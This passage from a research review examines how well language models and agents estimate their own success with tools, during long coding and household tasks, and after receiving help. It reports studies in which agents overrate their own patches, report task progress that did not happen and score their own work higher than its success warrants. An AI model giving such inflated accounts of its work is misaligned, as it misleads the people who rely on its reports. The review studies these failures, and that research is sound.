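The evidence is weaker for the other half of the explanation, that noise in the search results causes the overconfidence. The trained search model's accuracy figures match those from a later experiment in the same paper that searched a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is much less noisy than the web. Xuan and colleagues also tested the trained model with live web search on SimpleQA-verified, a set of short factual questions. If noise were the main cause, calibration should have been worse with live search, but the calibration error fell from 0.610 to 0.213.

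The success rate rose from 34.8% to 76.2%. A model that always stated about 96% confidence would produce nearly the same two calibration errors. The gap between confidence and success rate here seems to depend mostly on how often the search finds the answer, because confidence is close to the maximum whether or not it does.

The comparison between search and code has other weaknesses. The researchers tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the subject might explain the difference. Without a tool, confidence in wrong mathematics answers was already about 97%, so it had little room to rise. Training could also matter more than the tool. On Natural Questions, prompted search raised confidence in wrong answers by only 2.2 points, and training added another 4.7. A better test would offer each tool on the same questions and compare confidence after code runs cleanly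 with confidence after it fails.

### Search and code in larger models

The later search experiments by Xuan and colleagues included models of 4 and 7 billion parameters but had no baseline without tools. No published study appears to repeat their comparison of search and code on a larger model, though several address either search or code.

Coding agents remain overconfident even though they can run their programs. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 difficult software tasks and succeeded on 35%, 22% and 27%. When the same models reviewed the work afterwards, they estimated their chances of success at 73%, 77% and 61% on average. Read-only access kept the reviewers from seeing the test results, so they may have lacked the feedback that is supposed to make code tools helpful. The study has no condition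 without tools, so it can't show whether running code reduced the overconfidence.

Search agents are also overconfident, but their stated confidence can still help users pick out the better answers. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 30.5% of them right. When it stated 90% to 94% confidence, it was right only 53% of the time, the best result of any model tested. Below 70% confidence, accuracy was close to zero, and above 95% it was more than double the average.

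Frontier models can also trust search results too much. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) compared answers with and without search on 90 questions. When GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 were right without tools but an unreliable search result gave a different answer, they switched to that answer in 33% to 40% of cases. The samples were small, with an uncertainty range of 14% to 55% for Claude Sonnet 5, and each model answered only once per condition, so some switches may be due to chance. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' test, GPT-5 was much less likely to accept false claims from named websites. This may be because models trust a result more when their own search returned it, although the two studies also used different questions.

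Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) found in *BrowseComp-ZH* that turning on web search cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on hard Chinese questions from 23.2% to 7.6%. However, they had built the test to resist search, revising any question whose answer appeared on the first page of a search engine's results or that GPT-4o and DeepSeek could both answer easily with web access. The drop would probably be smaller on questions not selected this way, and search might even raise accuracy.

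Whether search helps also depends on the subject. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that search helped forecasting agents on economics and sports, but was often useless or harmful on politics and on science and technology. It cites *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) as evidence that search can improve calibration. In that study, models judged how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Models with search got 89.3% right, while reasoning models got 48.7%. But a model can look up how confident experts are, so the result doesn't show that search improves a model's estimate of its own success.

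### Tools for questions a model can already answer

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* that models often use tools on questions they can answer alone. This suggests that models underrate what they know, since overrating it would probably lead them to use tools too rarely.

The researchers measured what a model knows by having it answer each mathematics question 1,024 times without tools and taking the share of correct answers as its unaided success rate on that question. The standard error of this rate is at most 1.6 percentage points with 1,024 attempts, but can be as high as 18 with eight. They then sorted the questions by this rate, gave the model a Python interpreter, and counted how often the model used it in eight further attempts.

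The number of tool calls hardly depended on how often the model could answer the question without the tool. A model that knew its own ability would call the tool less often on questions it could already answer, but Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per question even where it was right more than 90% of the time unaided. Both Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Pro often made no calls on questions where their unaided success rate was below 20%.

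Zeng and colleagues also treat any question that a model gets right at least once in 1,024 attempts as within its ability. That is too generous for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once. The findings about questions above 90% don't depend on this definition.

Unneeded calls can also reduce accuracy. On grade-school problems that they usually solved alone, six models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 93.2% without tools and 86.4% with them. On problems that they usually failed, tools raised success from 16.4% to 46.0%. The models called tools almost equally often in both groups, 0.53 times per problem in the first and 0.58 in the second. These figures probably overstate both changes somewhat, because the researchers sorted the problems by the same eight unaided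 attempts that serve as the baseline, and chance affected which group some problems fell into. Repeating the test without tools would also have lowered accuracy slightly in the first group and raised it slightly in the second.

### Why overuse need not mean low confidence

A model can call a tool it doesn't need without underrating itself. Zeng and colleagues write the condition for a worthwhile call as

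P(right with tool) − P(right without tool) > (λ/R) · (extra cost),

where R is the reward for a right answer and λ is how much the model cares about cost. Developers usually reward only the final answer, which makes λ zero. A model that correctly estimates its chances at 95% alone and 96% with the tool should then call it every time.

This can't justify calls that make the model less accurate. But the formula depends on the difference between two estimates, and the model could get either one wrong. Suppose its real chances of being right are 95% alone and 86% with a tool. It might call the tool because it thinks its chance alone is only 80%, or because it thinks the tool would raise it to 99%. We can't tell which error it made by counting calls. Zeng and colleagues didn't ask the models for their confidence, and when other researchers do ask, models usually overrate their unaided answers.

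Rewards affect how often a model calls tools. During training that rewarded only correct answers, Qwen2.5-7B's tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. When the researchers subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each call, the trained model made 66.7% fewer calls, and its accuracy fell by about one point. In another experiment, they trained models to prefer correct solutions with few calls, which cut one model's calls by 82.8% and slightly improved its accuracy. They take this as evidence that the model had misjudged its own knowledge. But the training directly rewarded making fewer calls, so it could have changed how often the model calls tools without changing its estimate of its ability.

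The tool can also be another model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gave agents access to a specialist model that was worse at astronomy questions than they were. The agents rarely declined its help, although they would have done better without it.

### Recognising the need and making the call

A model might also judge its ability correctly and still fail to act on that judgement. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, looked for this in four small Qwen and Llama models. They counted a question as needing a tool if the model got it wrong at least once in ten attempts without one, so the same question can need a tool for one model but not for another.

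The models' choices didn't match their needs on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones. Not all of the errors were overuse:

| Model, on arithmetic | Called without needing to | Needed to call but didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% |

Qwen3-8B, which used the calculator far too often, used search too rarely on factual questions. General underconfidence can't explain both.

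Cheng and colleagues count a model as needing a tool unless it answers the question correctly ten times in a row. A model that is right 95% of the time on a question has about a 60% chance of doing this, so they would count it as needing a tool about 40% of the time. Zeng and colleagues would count the same question as one the model knows well. Some of the missed tool calls may therefore be reasonable decisions to answer without a tool.

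To find where the errors arise, the researchers trained one probe on the model's internal activations to predict whether it needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one. Both worked reasonably well on arithmetic, but need was harder to predict on factual questions. In the two models they traced in detail, most mismatches occurred when the first probe had correctly identified whether a tool was needed but the model didn't act accordingly. The two signals were also nearly unrelated in the layers just before the model starts its reply. The researchers found the same separation in Llama-3.1-70B, though they didn't report how often that model made the wrong choice.

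When the researchers used the first probe to force or block tool calls, Qwen3-8B's mismatches on new arithmetic questions fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a tool is needed, but not that the model treats it as a belief about itself. The probe may have learned to recognise features that make a question hard for any model, such as long numbers in a multiplication. Moran and Whiting found that models' answers about their own ability mostly reflect how hard a question is for models in general.

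The models were much worse at stating in words whether they needed a tool. When Cheng and colleagues first asked them whether a tool was necessary, their answers were only weakly related to their success. Llama-3.1-8B said it needed no tool for any of the factual questions, although it had failed more than a quarter of them at least once. Asking also changed whether the models then used a tool. Qwen3-8B made a different choice about whether to use the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic questions when it was asked first, so a test that begins by asking for a self-assessment may not show how the model behaves when a user just gives it the task.

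## Confidence as a long task progresses

On a long task, an agent's own earlier work acts as help. A coding agent has less left to do after each step, such as finding the faulty function, reproducing the bug or drafting a fix. The result of each step is also evidence about whether the agent will succeed. A passing test suggests that success is more likely, while a bug the agent can't reproduce suggests that it is less likely.

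### The probability of eventual success

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, defines what an agent's confidence at step t should match:

P(Y = 1 | hₜ).

Y is 1 if the agent eventually completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The history hₜ contains the instructions, the agent's actions and everything the environment returned. The probability that Y = 1 given hₜ is different from the chance that the latest step was correct. Most long tasks can be completed in many ways, so there is often no single correct step, and a sensible step can still be part of a run that fails.

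The probability also depends on who will finish the work and with what resources. A half-finished fix that is promising with 40 tool calls left may be nearly worthless with three. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the value of a partial run by continuing from it, and stresses that this value is relative to the agent and its budget. In that paper, 31% of the continuations used up the remaining budget.

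If an agent's estimates of its chance of success are correct, their average across all runs stays the same as the runs progress, which makes errors easy to spot. Suppose an agent completes 40% of its debugging tasks. Within ten tool calls, it reproduces the bug in 80% of the runs that will succeed and 40% of the runs that will fail. By Bayes' rule, its chance of success is then 57% if it has reproduced the bug and 18% if it hasn't. It reproduces the bug in 56% of runs and doesn't in the other 44%, so the average is still 40%.

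The average correct estimate over a fixed set of tasks therefore stays the same throughout the work, as it does when a model predicts how well it will do with reasoning and then reasons. The success rate for the set also stays the same, so any change in average confidence is an excess update. A fall in confidence can still be an improvement if the agent started out overconfident.

AUROC can't detect this kind of drift because it depends only on the order of the estimates. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that an agent's confidence can look acceptable on standard measures and still be badly scaled as a series of probabilities. If an agent adds 20 percentage points to every estimate, software that asks for human help when the estimate is below 50% will ask too rarely.

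### Estimates after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues tracked the confidence of five OpenAI models and five Claude models through 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported issue in a software repository. Each agent had up to 70 tool calls, a limit that rarely mattered. After every call it estimated its chance of resolving the issue with the calls it had left, and after submitting its work it gave a final estimate. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent that the test was about the accuracy of these estimates and warned that some tasks might be impossible.

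All ten models were overconfident, and most did not estimate more accurately as they became familiar with each task, though the researchers had expected them to. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less so.

As they worked, most of the OpenAI models got better at discriminating between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail, though GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort did not. The Sonnet models improved in the early steps because they quickly grew confident on the tasks they went on to solve, which raised their AUROC. Their confidence then slowly rose on the tasks they went on to fail, which lowered their AUROC below its level after the first call.

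Agents finish at different times, so Barkan and colleagues carried each finished agent's last estimate forward to the later steps. Every average therefore covers the same tasks, so the rise in overconfidence can't come from easy tasks dropping out. Changes late in the experiment come only from agents that were still working. Those agents probably had the harder tasks, yet the Sonnet models among them kept growing more confident.

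Several Sonnet models discriminated better again when they reflected on their submitted work. Still, only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better at the end than after the first call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off.

Reasoning models did no better than the others on either measure, and some did worse. The researchers let these models reason here, though not in the single-step tests. Unlike in the paper's experiment with paid contracts, the agents never learned whether they had succeeded on earlier tasks, so they had no record of failures that could correct their optimism.

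### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, a separate copy of the same model, rather than the agent doing the work, estimated the agent's success. The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files.

The judging copy could read the repository but couldn't run or change any code. Before the work began, it received only the task and the repository. During the work, it received the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the agent's steps. Afterwards, it received the proposed patch (the changes to the code) and the repository with the patch applied.

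| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% of the steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After seeing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

Each column should be constant and equal to the actual success rate. Instead, Claude's estimates were 10 points too low three-quarters of the way through the task and 34 points too high once the patch was finished. The judge of the patch did not see the steps that led to it, so it may have missed the difficulties in producing it. Yoon and colleagues similarly found that a model became overconfident after another model edited the false starts out of its reasoning.

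The drop in confidence during the work didn't help identify failures. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude's, but average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude's confidence fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work, but it had only 22 successes, so the rise could be due to chance.

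The fall did reduce GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error, from 0.32 at the first checkpoint to 0.19 at the last, because the model's average estimate moved closer to 35%. The later estimates would have given a user a better idea of how many runs would succeed, but wouldn't have helped them decide which ones to stop.

Estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after seeing the patch. The AUROCs were 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. This difference could be chance. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily (for Claude, 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after), and if neither kind of estimate were better, three independent comparisons would all favor the earlier one about one time in eight. Still, seeing the patch gave the judges no clear advantage, although it contained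 much more information about the outcome.

A patch can mislead the judge. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the judge gave the agent a 45% chance of success and pointed out that it would need to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on. The judge raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a patch with plausible logic, but the patch failed.

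The researchers also used 25 tasks to test whether models favour their own work. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches a 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, which the researchers interpreted as self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. Both models may have given GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher ratings because they were better, since GPT-5.2-Codex solved more of the 100 tasks. All four averages were far above the patches' actual success rates.

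### Asking the judge to find bugs

A prompt that told the judge to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps in the patch before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence. Average estimates fell to 61% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude, and calibration error fell by 0.12 or 0.13 for each model. The closer inspection raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

In one case, a patch was supposed to make the book catalogue OpenLibrary return an extra identifier, but it failed. The ordinary judge had given it an 85% chance of success because the one-line addition looked sensible. The bug-finding judge had given it 25% because a later function would still leave the identifier out.

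An average can fall in this way even if the judge finds no real bugs. Mei and colleagues' critical reviews of reasoning left this possibility open because they didn't report AUROC. Here the researchers tested it by comparing how much the prompt lowered confidence in good and bad patches:

| Model | Drop for working patches | Drop for failed patches | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, bug-finding prompt |
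|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding prompt lowered all estimates by about the same amount, without making the model better at recognising failures. Recalibration can lower estimates without a second inspection, by fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates. This cut GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Such a low error is easy to reach, though, because giving every patch the overall success rate of 35% would reduce it to zero.

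Gemini and Claude lowered their confidence more for failed patches than for successful ones, as they should if they were finding real bugs. With so few successes, chance could explain the difference in both models (p = 0.18 for Gemini and p = 0.09 for Claude).

The prompt also changed how often the models agreed. If an estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks when asked before starting work, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right. Agreement between several overconfident models is therefore weak evidence that a task will succeed.

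### Why mid-task confidence rises in one study and falls in another

The Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment grew more confident as they worked, while the judges in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* grew less confident. The judges' confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so they can't mainly have been reacting to signs of failure. That makes it less likely that the two results differ because agents run into more trouble on SWE-bench Pro's harder tasks.

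The choice of judge probably matters more. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent to judge itself in the same conversation where it had done the work and given its earlier estimates. Models tend to stick to their earlier positions when they can see them, as Gemma did with its visible answers. In the other study, a fresh copy that had taken no earlier position judged the work, and the prompt told it to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. That is close to asking it to look for bugs, which also lowered confidence in finished patches.

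Whether confidence rises or falls during a single run can also depend on exactly what the model is asked. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in simulated homes, such as washing your face and then eating bread. Before each action, the model listed the task requirements it had already met and those it expected to have met by the end, and stated its confidence in each list. The simulator recorded which requirements were actually met, and sometimes made an action fail or an object drop without reporting an error.

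All eight models became more likely to overestimate their current progress as they worked. Late in the runs, they overestimated it by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. But their forecasts of the final result became more accurate, falling from near-complete success at the start towards the actual result, though they were generally still too high at the end.

The question asked doesn't fully explain the difference, because Barkan and colleagues also asked for a forecast of the final result, and the Sonnet models' forecasts rose. The agents in the two studies also had different evidence. A household agent had at most 15 rounds, saw how many were left, and could usually see the state of its task, such as whether the bread was still there. A coding agent rarely ran short of tool calls, and the tests that decided its success ran only after it had submitted, so its work could look more and more complete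 with little evidence to the contrary. This difference in evidence would fit the results, but none of these studies varied the judge, the question and the evidence separately.

*EmbodiedMonitor* also shows how imagined progress raises confidence. Agents often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. One agent that was supposed to eat bread ate an eggplant and reported progress with 96% confidence. Some models made most of their false reports because they mistook the object. Others mainly counted steps whose conditions they hadn't met, such as sitting down with the door open when the task required closing it first.

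These mistakes also affected the forecasts. When an agent left its forecast unchanged, its confidence in that forecast rose after both true and false reports of progress, though by less after false ones. When an agent revised its forecast at the same time as a false report, its estimate of final completion rose by an average of 30.6 points and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Yang and colleagues also found that confidence generally fell after an explicit error message. This matches the argument that code tools can restrain confidence when they show that something went wrong.

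### Difficulty and elapsed steps mistaken for foresight

An agent's confidence can predict success even if it doesn't reflect how the current attempt is going, because it may reflect only how easy the task is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two tasks from the software project Django. An agent attempted each task ten times, succeeding nine times on the first and once on the second. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure, and every attempt at the second 90%, gets an AUROC of 0.9 over the 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because every attempt gets the same score.

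Large benchmarks have the same problem, since almost all pairs of a successful and a failed run come from different tasks. In 80,036 runs by three Llama models, predicting the outcome from only the model's failure rate on each task gave an AUROC of 0.945. A predictor using the first five turns of the run scored 0.686 overall, but 0.543 at separating successes from failures by the same model on the same task. After 20 turns, this same-task score was 0.653. In another 67,074 runs, by Qwen3-Coder-480B, the same-task score never rose above 0.502 in the first 20 turns.

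A score based only on elapsed steps can also appear to predict success. Suppose a successful run takes five steps and a failed one continues to a limit of 50. If we score every step by how early it comes, a random step from the successful run will score higher than a random step from the failed one about 95% of the time. This happens only because the failed run lasts longer, since the score uses no information about the work.

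Hathidara measured how much of an agent's apparent foresight comes from these two sources. Qwen2.5-7B played ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, with several attempts at each of 128 tasks. It stated at every step how likely it was to succeed. The table compares the AUROC of this confidence with that of a score based only on the step number, where earlier steps get higher scores:

| Steps compared | Stated confidence | Step number alone |
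|---|---|---|
| Any two steps | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| Any two of the first three steps | 0.689 | 0.499 |
| Two steps from the same task | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| The same step of the same task | 0.633 | 0.500 |

Over whole runs, the step number predicted success better than the model's confidence did. When Hathidara held both the task and the step fixed, the step number could no longer predict success, but confidence still scored 0.633, with an uncertainty range of 0.565 to 0.715. The model could therefore partly predict whether its attempts would succeed, but less well than the 0.740 suggests. It was much better at ranking tasks, with an AUROC of 0.825 for its average confidence over the first three steps of each task. Training on outcomes mainly strengthened this ability.

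Both coding studies have this limitation. Each agent attempted each task only once, so their AUROCs only compare different tasks. When an OpenAI model's AUROC rose during Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the model may have been learning how hard the task was rather than how well its attempt was going. Judging difficulty is useful for choosing which tasks to attempt, but it doesn't show that the model can tell when to abandon a run and start again.

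The timing of an estimate can also reveal how much of the run is left. A checkpoint at 75% of a run can be placed only after the run has ended, because nobody knows the final length while the agent is working. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore count turns from the start. The fractional checkpoints in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* can't be used in a live system. If a judge learns that a run is three-quarters over and the fix isn't finished, it also has a reason for doubt that a working agent lacks.

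A long run is not a reliable sign that an agent will fail. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the link between length and failure reverses depending on whether the comparison controls for the agent or for the difficulty of the task. The agent's behavior predicted success more consistently. Agents that read the relevant code before editing it and spent effort checking their work succeeded more often, and the difference between reading first and editing first was visible within ten steps.

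### Confidence read from the run or the model's activations

Besides asking a model to state its confidence, researchers can train a separate predictor on the records of its runs. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) summarized the token probabilities of a whole run in 48 numbers, including measures of how much the probabilities varied within a step and how they changed from the first step to the last. They then trained a simple statistical model on runs with known outcomes to estimate the probability of success from these numbers.

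The trained predictor beat stated confidence on all three question sets with figures in the main results. On the science questions in GPQA, AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.706 and calibration error fell from 0.454 to 0.102. On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. Most of that drop in calibration error probably comes from learning that agents nearly always fail these questions, which any predictor trained on outcomes can do.

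A model's token probabilities may contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. In recordings of Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, Hathidara found that the model's average certainty about its next token predicted success with an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.517 for stated confidence. Adjusting for step number and output length lowered the AUROC for token certainty only to 0.707. The comparison puts stated confidence at some disadvantage, because the model often failed to state its confidence and Hathidara counted those cases as 50%.

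Internal activations did better still in Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*. They tested three small coding models on command-line, database and Python tasks of at most ten turns. One of their methods measures how the activations change over the run. The other takes the activations at the end of each action, averages them, and trains a probe to predict success. The AUROCs for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, were:

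| Source of confidence | Command line | Database | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.627 | 0.624 | 0.555 |
| Zhang and colleagues' 48 numbers | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.655 |
| Change in activations | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.646 |
| Activations at each action | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.711 |

One of the two activation methods had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine combinations of model and task type, but the methods ranked differently on calibration error. On Python tasks, for example, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's average token probability had a calibration error of only 0.002 after recalibration, although its AUROC of 0.520 was barely above chance.

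These predictors use the whole run, so they estimate confidence after the run rather than forecast its outcome. Mammen and colleagues used one attempt per task and did not test stated confidence. The probe may partly detect task difficulty, and the same may be true of a probe for whether a model needs a tool.

Other probes do seem to predict failure early. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-1.7B's activations had an AUROC of 0.591 in the first round of WebShop, a simulated shopping task, and 0.896 by the third. In another environment, TextCraft, probes on two small models scored 0.81 and 0.86 after one round, when an agent has done very little that could distinguish a good attempt from a bad one.

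Task difficulty could explain much of that. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts by the same model on the same coding task, early signals from both the activations and the visible record of the run were weak. The signals were stronger later in the runs and for weaker agents, so the small models in *Doomed from the Start* may really have been easier to predict.

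## Whether models mistake help for their own ability

An agent that fixes a bug with a colleague's advice may have to fix a similar one alone the next day. It has mistaken help for ability if the first fix makes it overestimate how often it can fix such bugs alone.

This error is in one respect easier to test for than a model's overconfidence while it has help. Help usually doesn't change a model's unaided success rate, so it shouldn't change the model's average estimate of that rate either. The hard-easy effect can't hide an error here, because the tasks are no easier for the model to do alone.

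### People who have had help

Psychologists looked for this error in people first. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) had some participants search the internet for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zipper works, while others did not. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, although their searches had taught them nothing about the new topics. The researchers did not test how well participants could explain these topics, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the searchers simply knew more.

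Ward (2021), in *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own*, came closer to a full test. Participants who had used Google to answer general-knowledge questions became more confident in their own memory. They also overestimated how much they would know without the internet.

Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the finding that people who search for explanations rate their ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching, in *Understanding Why Searching the Internet Inflates Confidence in Explanatory Ability*. Since both groups saw the same information, searching itself must have added to their confidence. Xuan and colleagues suspected that search agents may also grow more confident just because they have run a search.

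Research on chatbot users often measures how well people judge work they did with help, which is a different question from whether they mistake that help for their own ability. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logical reasoning problems from the US law-school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than earlier test-takers without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points, or 20 percentage points. This shows overconfidence in aided work, but the participants might still have judged accurately how well they would do without ChatGPT.

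*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared how much students felt they had understood with how much they had learned. The study assigned 85 participants to a standard chatbot or to one of three versions designed to make them think harder. Users of the standard chatbot felt that they understood a lot but learned the least. Those given guided hints learned the most, while perceived understanding was closest to actual understanding among those given explanations from their "future self".

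A researcher can measure a language model's unaided success rate directly by giving it the same question in a fresh session, as many times as necessary. This doesn't work with human participants because a person can't unread an explanation, so the researcher needs new questions or a second group of people to find out what the person could have done alone.

### Estimating ability after seeing the answer

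Suppose a model is given a maths problem together with its answer, 623, and must estimate how often it would have found that answer alone. The answer could mislead the model by seeming obvious in hindsight, but the model can also work through the problem and check whether it gets 623. A model that does this carefully should judge its unaided ability better with the answer than without it.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes a task of this kind in a benchmark of how well models predict their own behaviour. The model sees a question, usually with the correct answer, and estimates the probability that its own answer would be right. The score for each question is 1 − (r − g)², where r is this estimate and g is the model's success rate on the original question, measured in separate runs without the answer.

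In one example, a straight man spends a long time trying on clothes while a gay man stands and watches, and the question is which of them was uninterested in fashion. Claude Opus 4.7 chose "not enough information" in all five runs, but the answer marked correct was the gay man. After seeing that answer, the model noted that it might lean towards "not enough information", yet still gave itself a 60% chance of being right. The researchers picked this case to illustrate a failure, so it can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. It is also an odd example of a model overrating its ability, since Opus 4.7 probably avoided the marked answer out of caution about stereotypes.

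Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.789 on this task with the correct answer shown and 0.759 with it hidden, so seeing the answer made their estimates slightly more accurate. But neither score is good. A model that always estimated 50% would score at least 0.75, because its estimate could never be more than 50 points from the truth.

These scores can't show whether seeing the answer raised the models' estimates. If a model solves a problem 70% of the time, estimates of 60% with the answer hidden and 80% with it shown would get the same score, even though the model went from underrating itself to overrating itself. To detect this shift, the researchers would have to report the average estimate and average success rate in each condition.

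Another problem is that the question is ambiguous. For maths problems, the model has to estimate the probability that "your answer will be the correct numeric answer", with no instruction to imagine that it had never seen the answer. The model could reasonably interpret this as allowing it to use the answer in front of it, in which case an estimate near 100% would be correct. A prompt meant to test whether a model overrates its unaided ability needs an explicit statement that the help is no longer available.

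### Asking whether the help was necessary

Moran and Whiting did ask explicitly. Besides the advance judgements described earlier, they collected what they call counterfactual judgements. They took questions that a model had answered correctly with help, showed it the question and the help again, told it that it had been right, and asked whether it could have done so without the help. The help depended on the benchmark:

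- a Wikipedia passage for the trivia questions in SQuAD
- the answer options for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU
- a worked solution with the final answer removed, for two sets of maths problems
- background facts for SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks

This comes very close to the test for borrowed competence. However, the researchers asked only about successes, so the correct rate of "yes" answers can differ from the model's usual success rate. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems alone and 80 with help, including all of the original 40. If the researchers then ask whether it could have solved each of those 80 alone, it should say "yes" for 50% of them, even though its unaided success rate on the full set is 40%.

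Moran and Whiting don't report how many of the "yes" answers were wrong. They report how closely the models' shared view of which questions they could answer matched their shared pattern of success. These are the correlations across questions, before and after the models had seen the help:

| Questions | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia passage | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer options | 0.38 | −0.31 |
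| MATH | Worked solution | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Omni-MATH | Worked solution | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| SciCode | Background facts | 0.28 | 0.09 |

On SQuAD, the models' judgements tracked success less well after they had seen the passage. On MMLU-Pro, the relationship reversed, possibly because some multiple-choice questions are nearly impossible without their options but look easy once the options are visible. On the maths problems, judgements tracked success slightly better after the help, perhaps because a worked solution shows how hard the problem is.

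Part of the change could also come from which questions were counted. The "after" column leaves out the questions a model got wrong with help, which removes many of the hardest ones and so can weaken a correlation. The researchers treat their analysis of the maths and programming sets as exploratory, because those data broke an assumption of their statistical method. The table suggests that seeing help can change which tasks a model thinks it could do alone, but it doesn't show that models overestimate how many they could do.

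### Recognising that a hint decided the answer

A model can judge its unaided ability only if it can identify which of its answers depended on help. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving models questions with a suggested answer, showing each model its own response, and asking whether removing the suggestion would change its answer.

One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The cue was the user's opinion, such as "I'm pretty sure the poster is not the asshole". The other set used MMLU questions with cues such as a professor's opinion or a tick next to one option. The researchers ran each question ten times with the cue and ten times without. They counted the cue as decisive if it raised the rate of the suggested answer by at least 50 percentage points, and as irrelevant if it changed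 the rate by at most 15 points. Each model judged 150 decisive and 150 irrelevant cases from each set.

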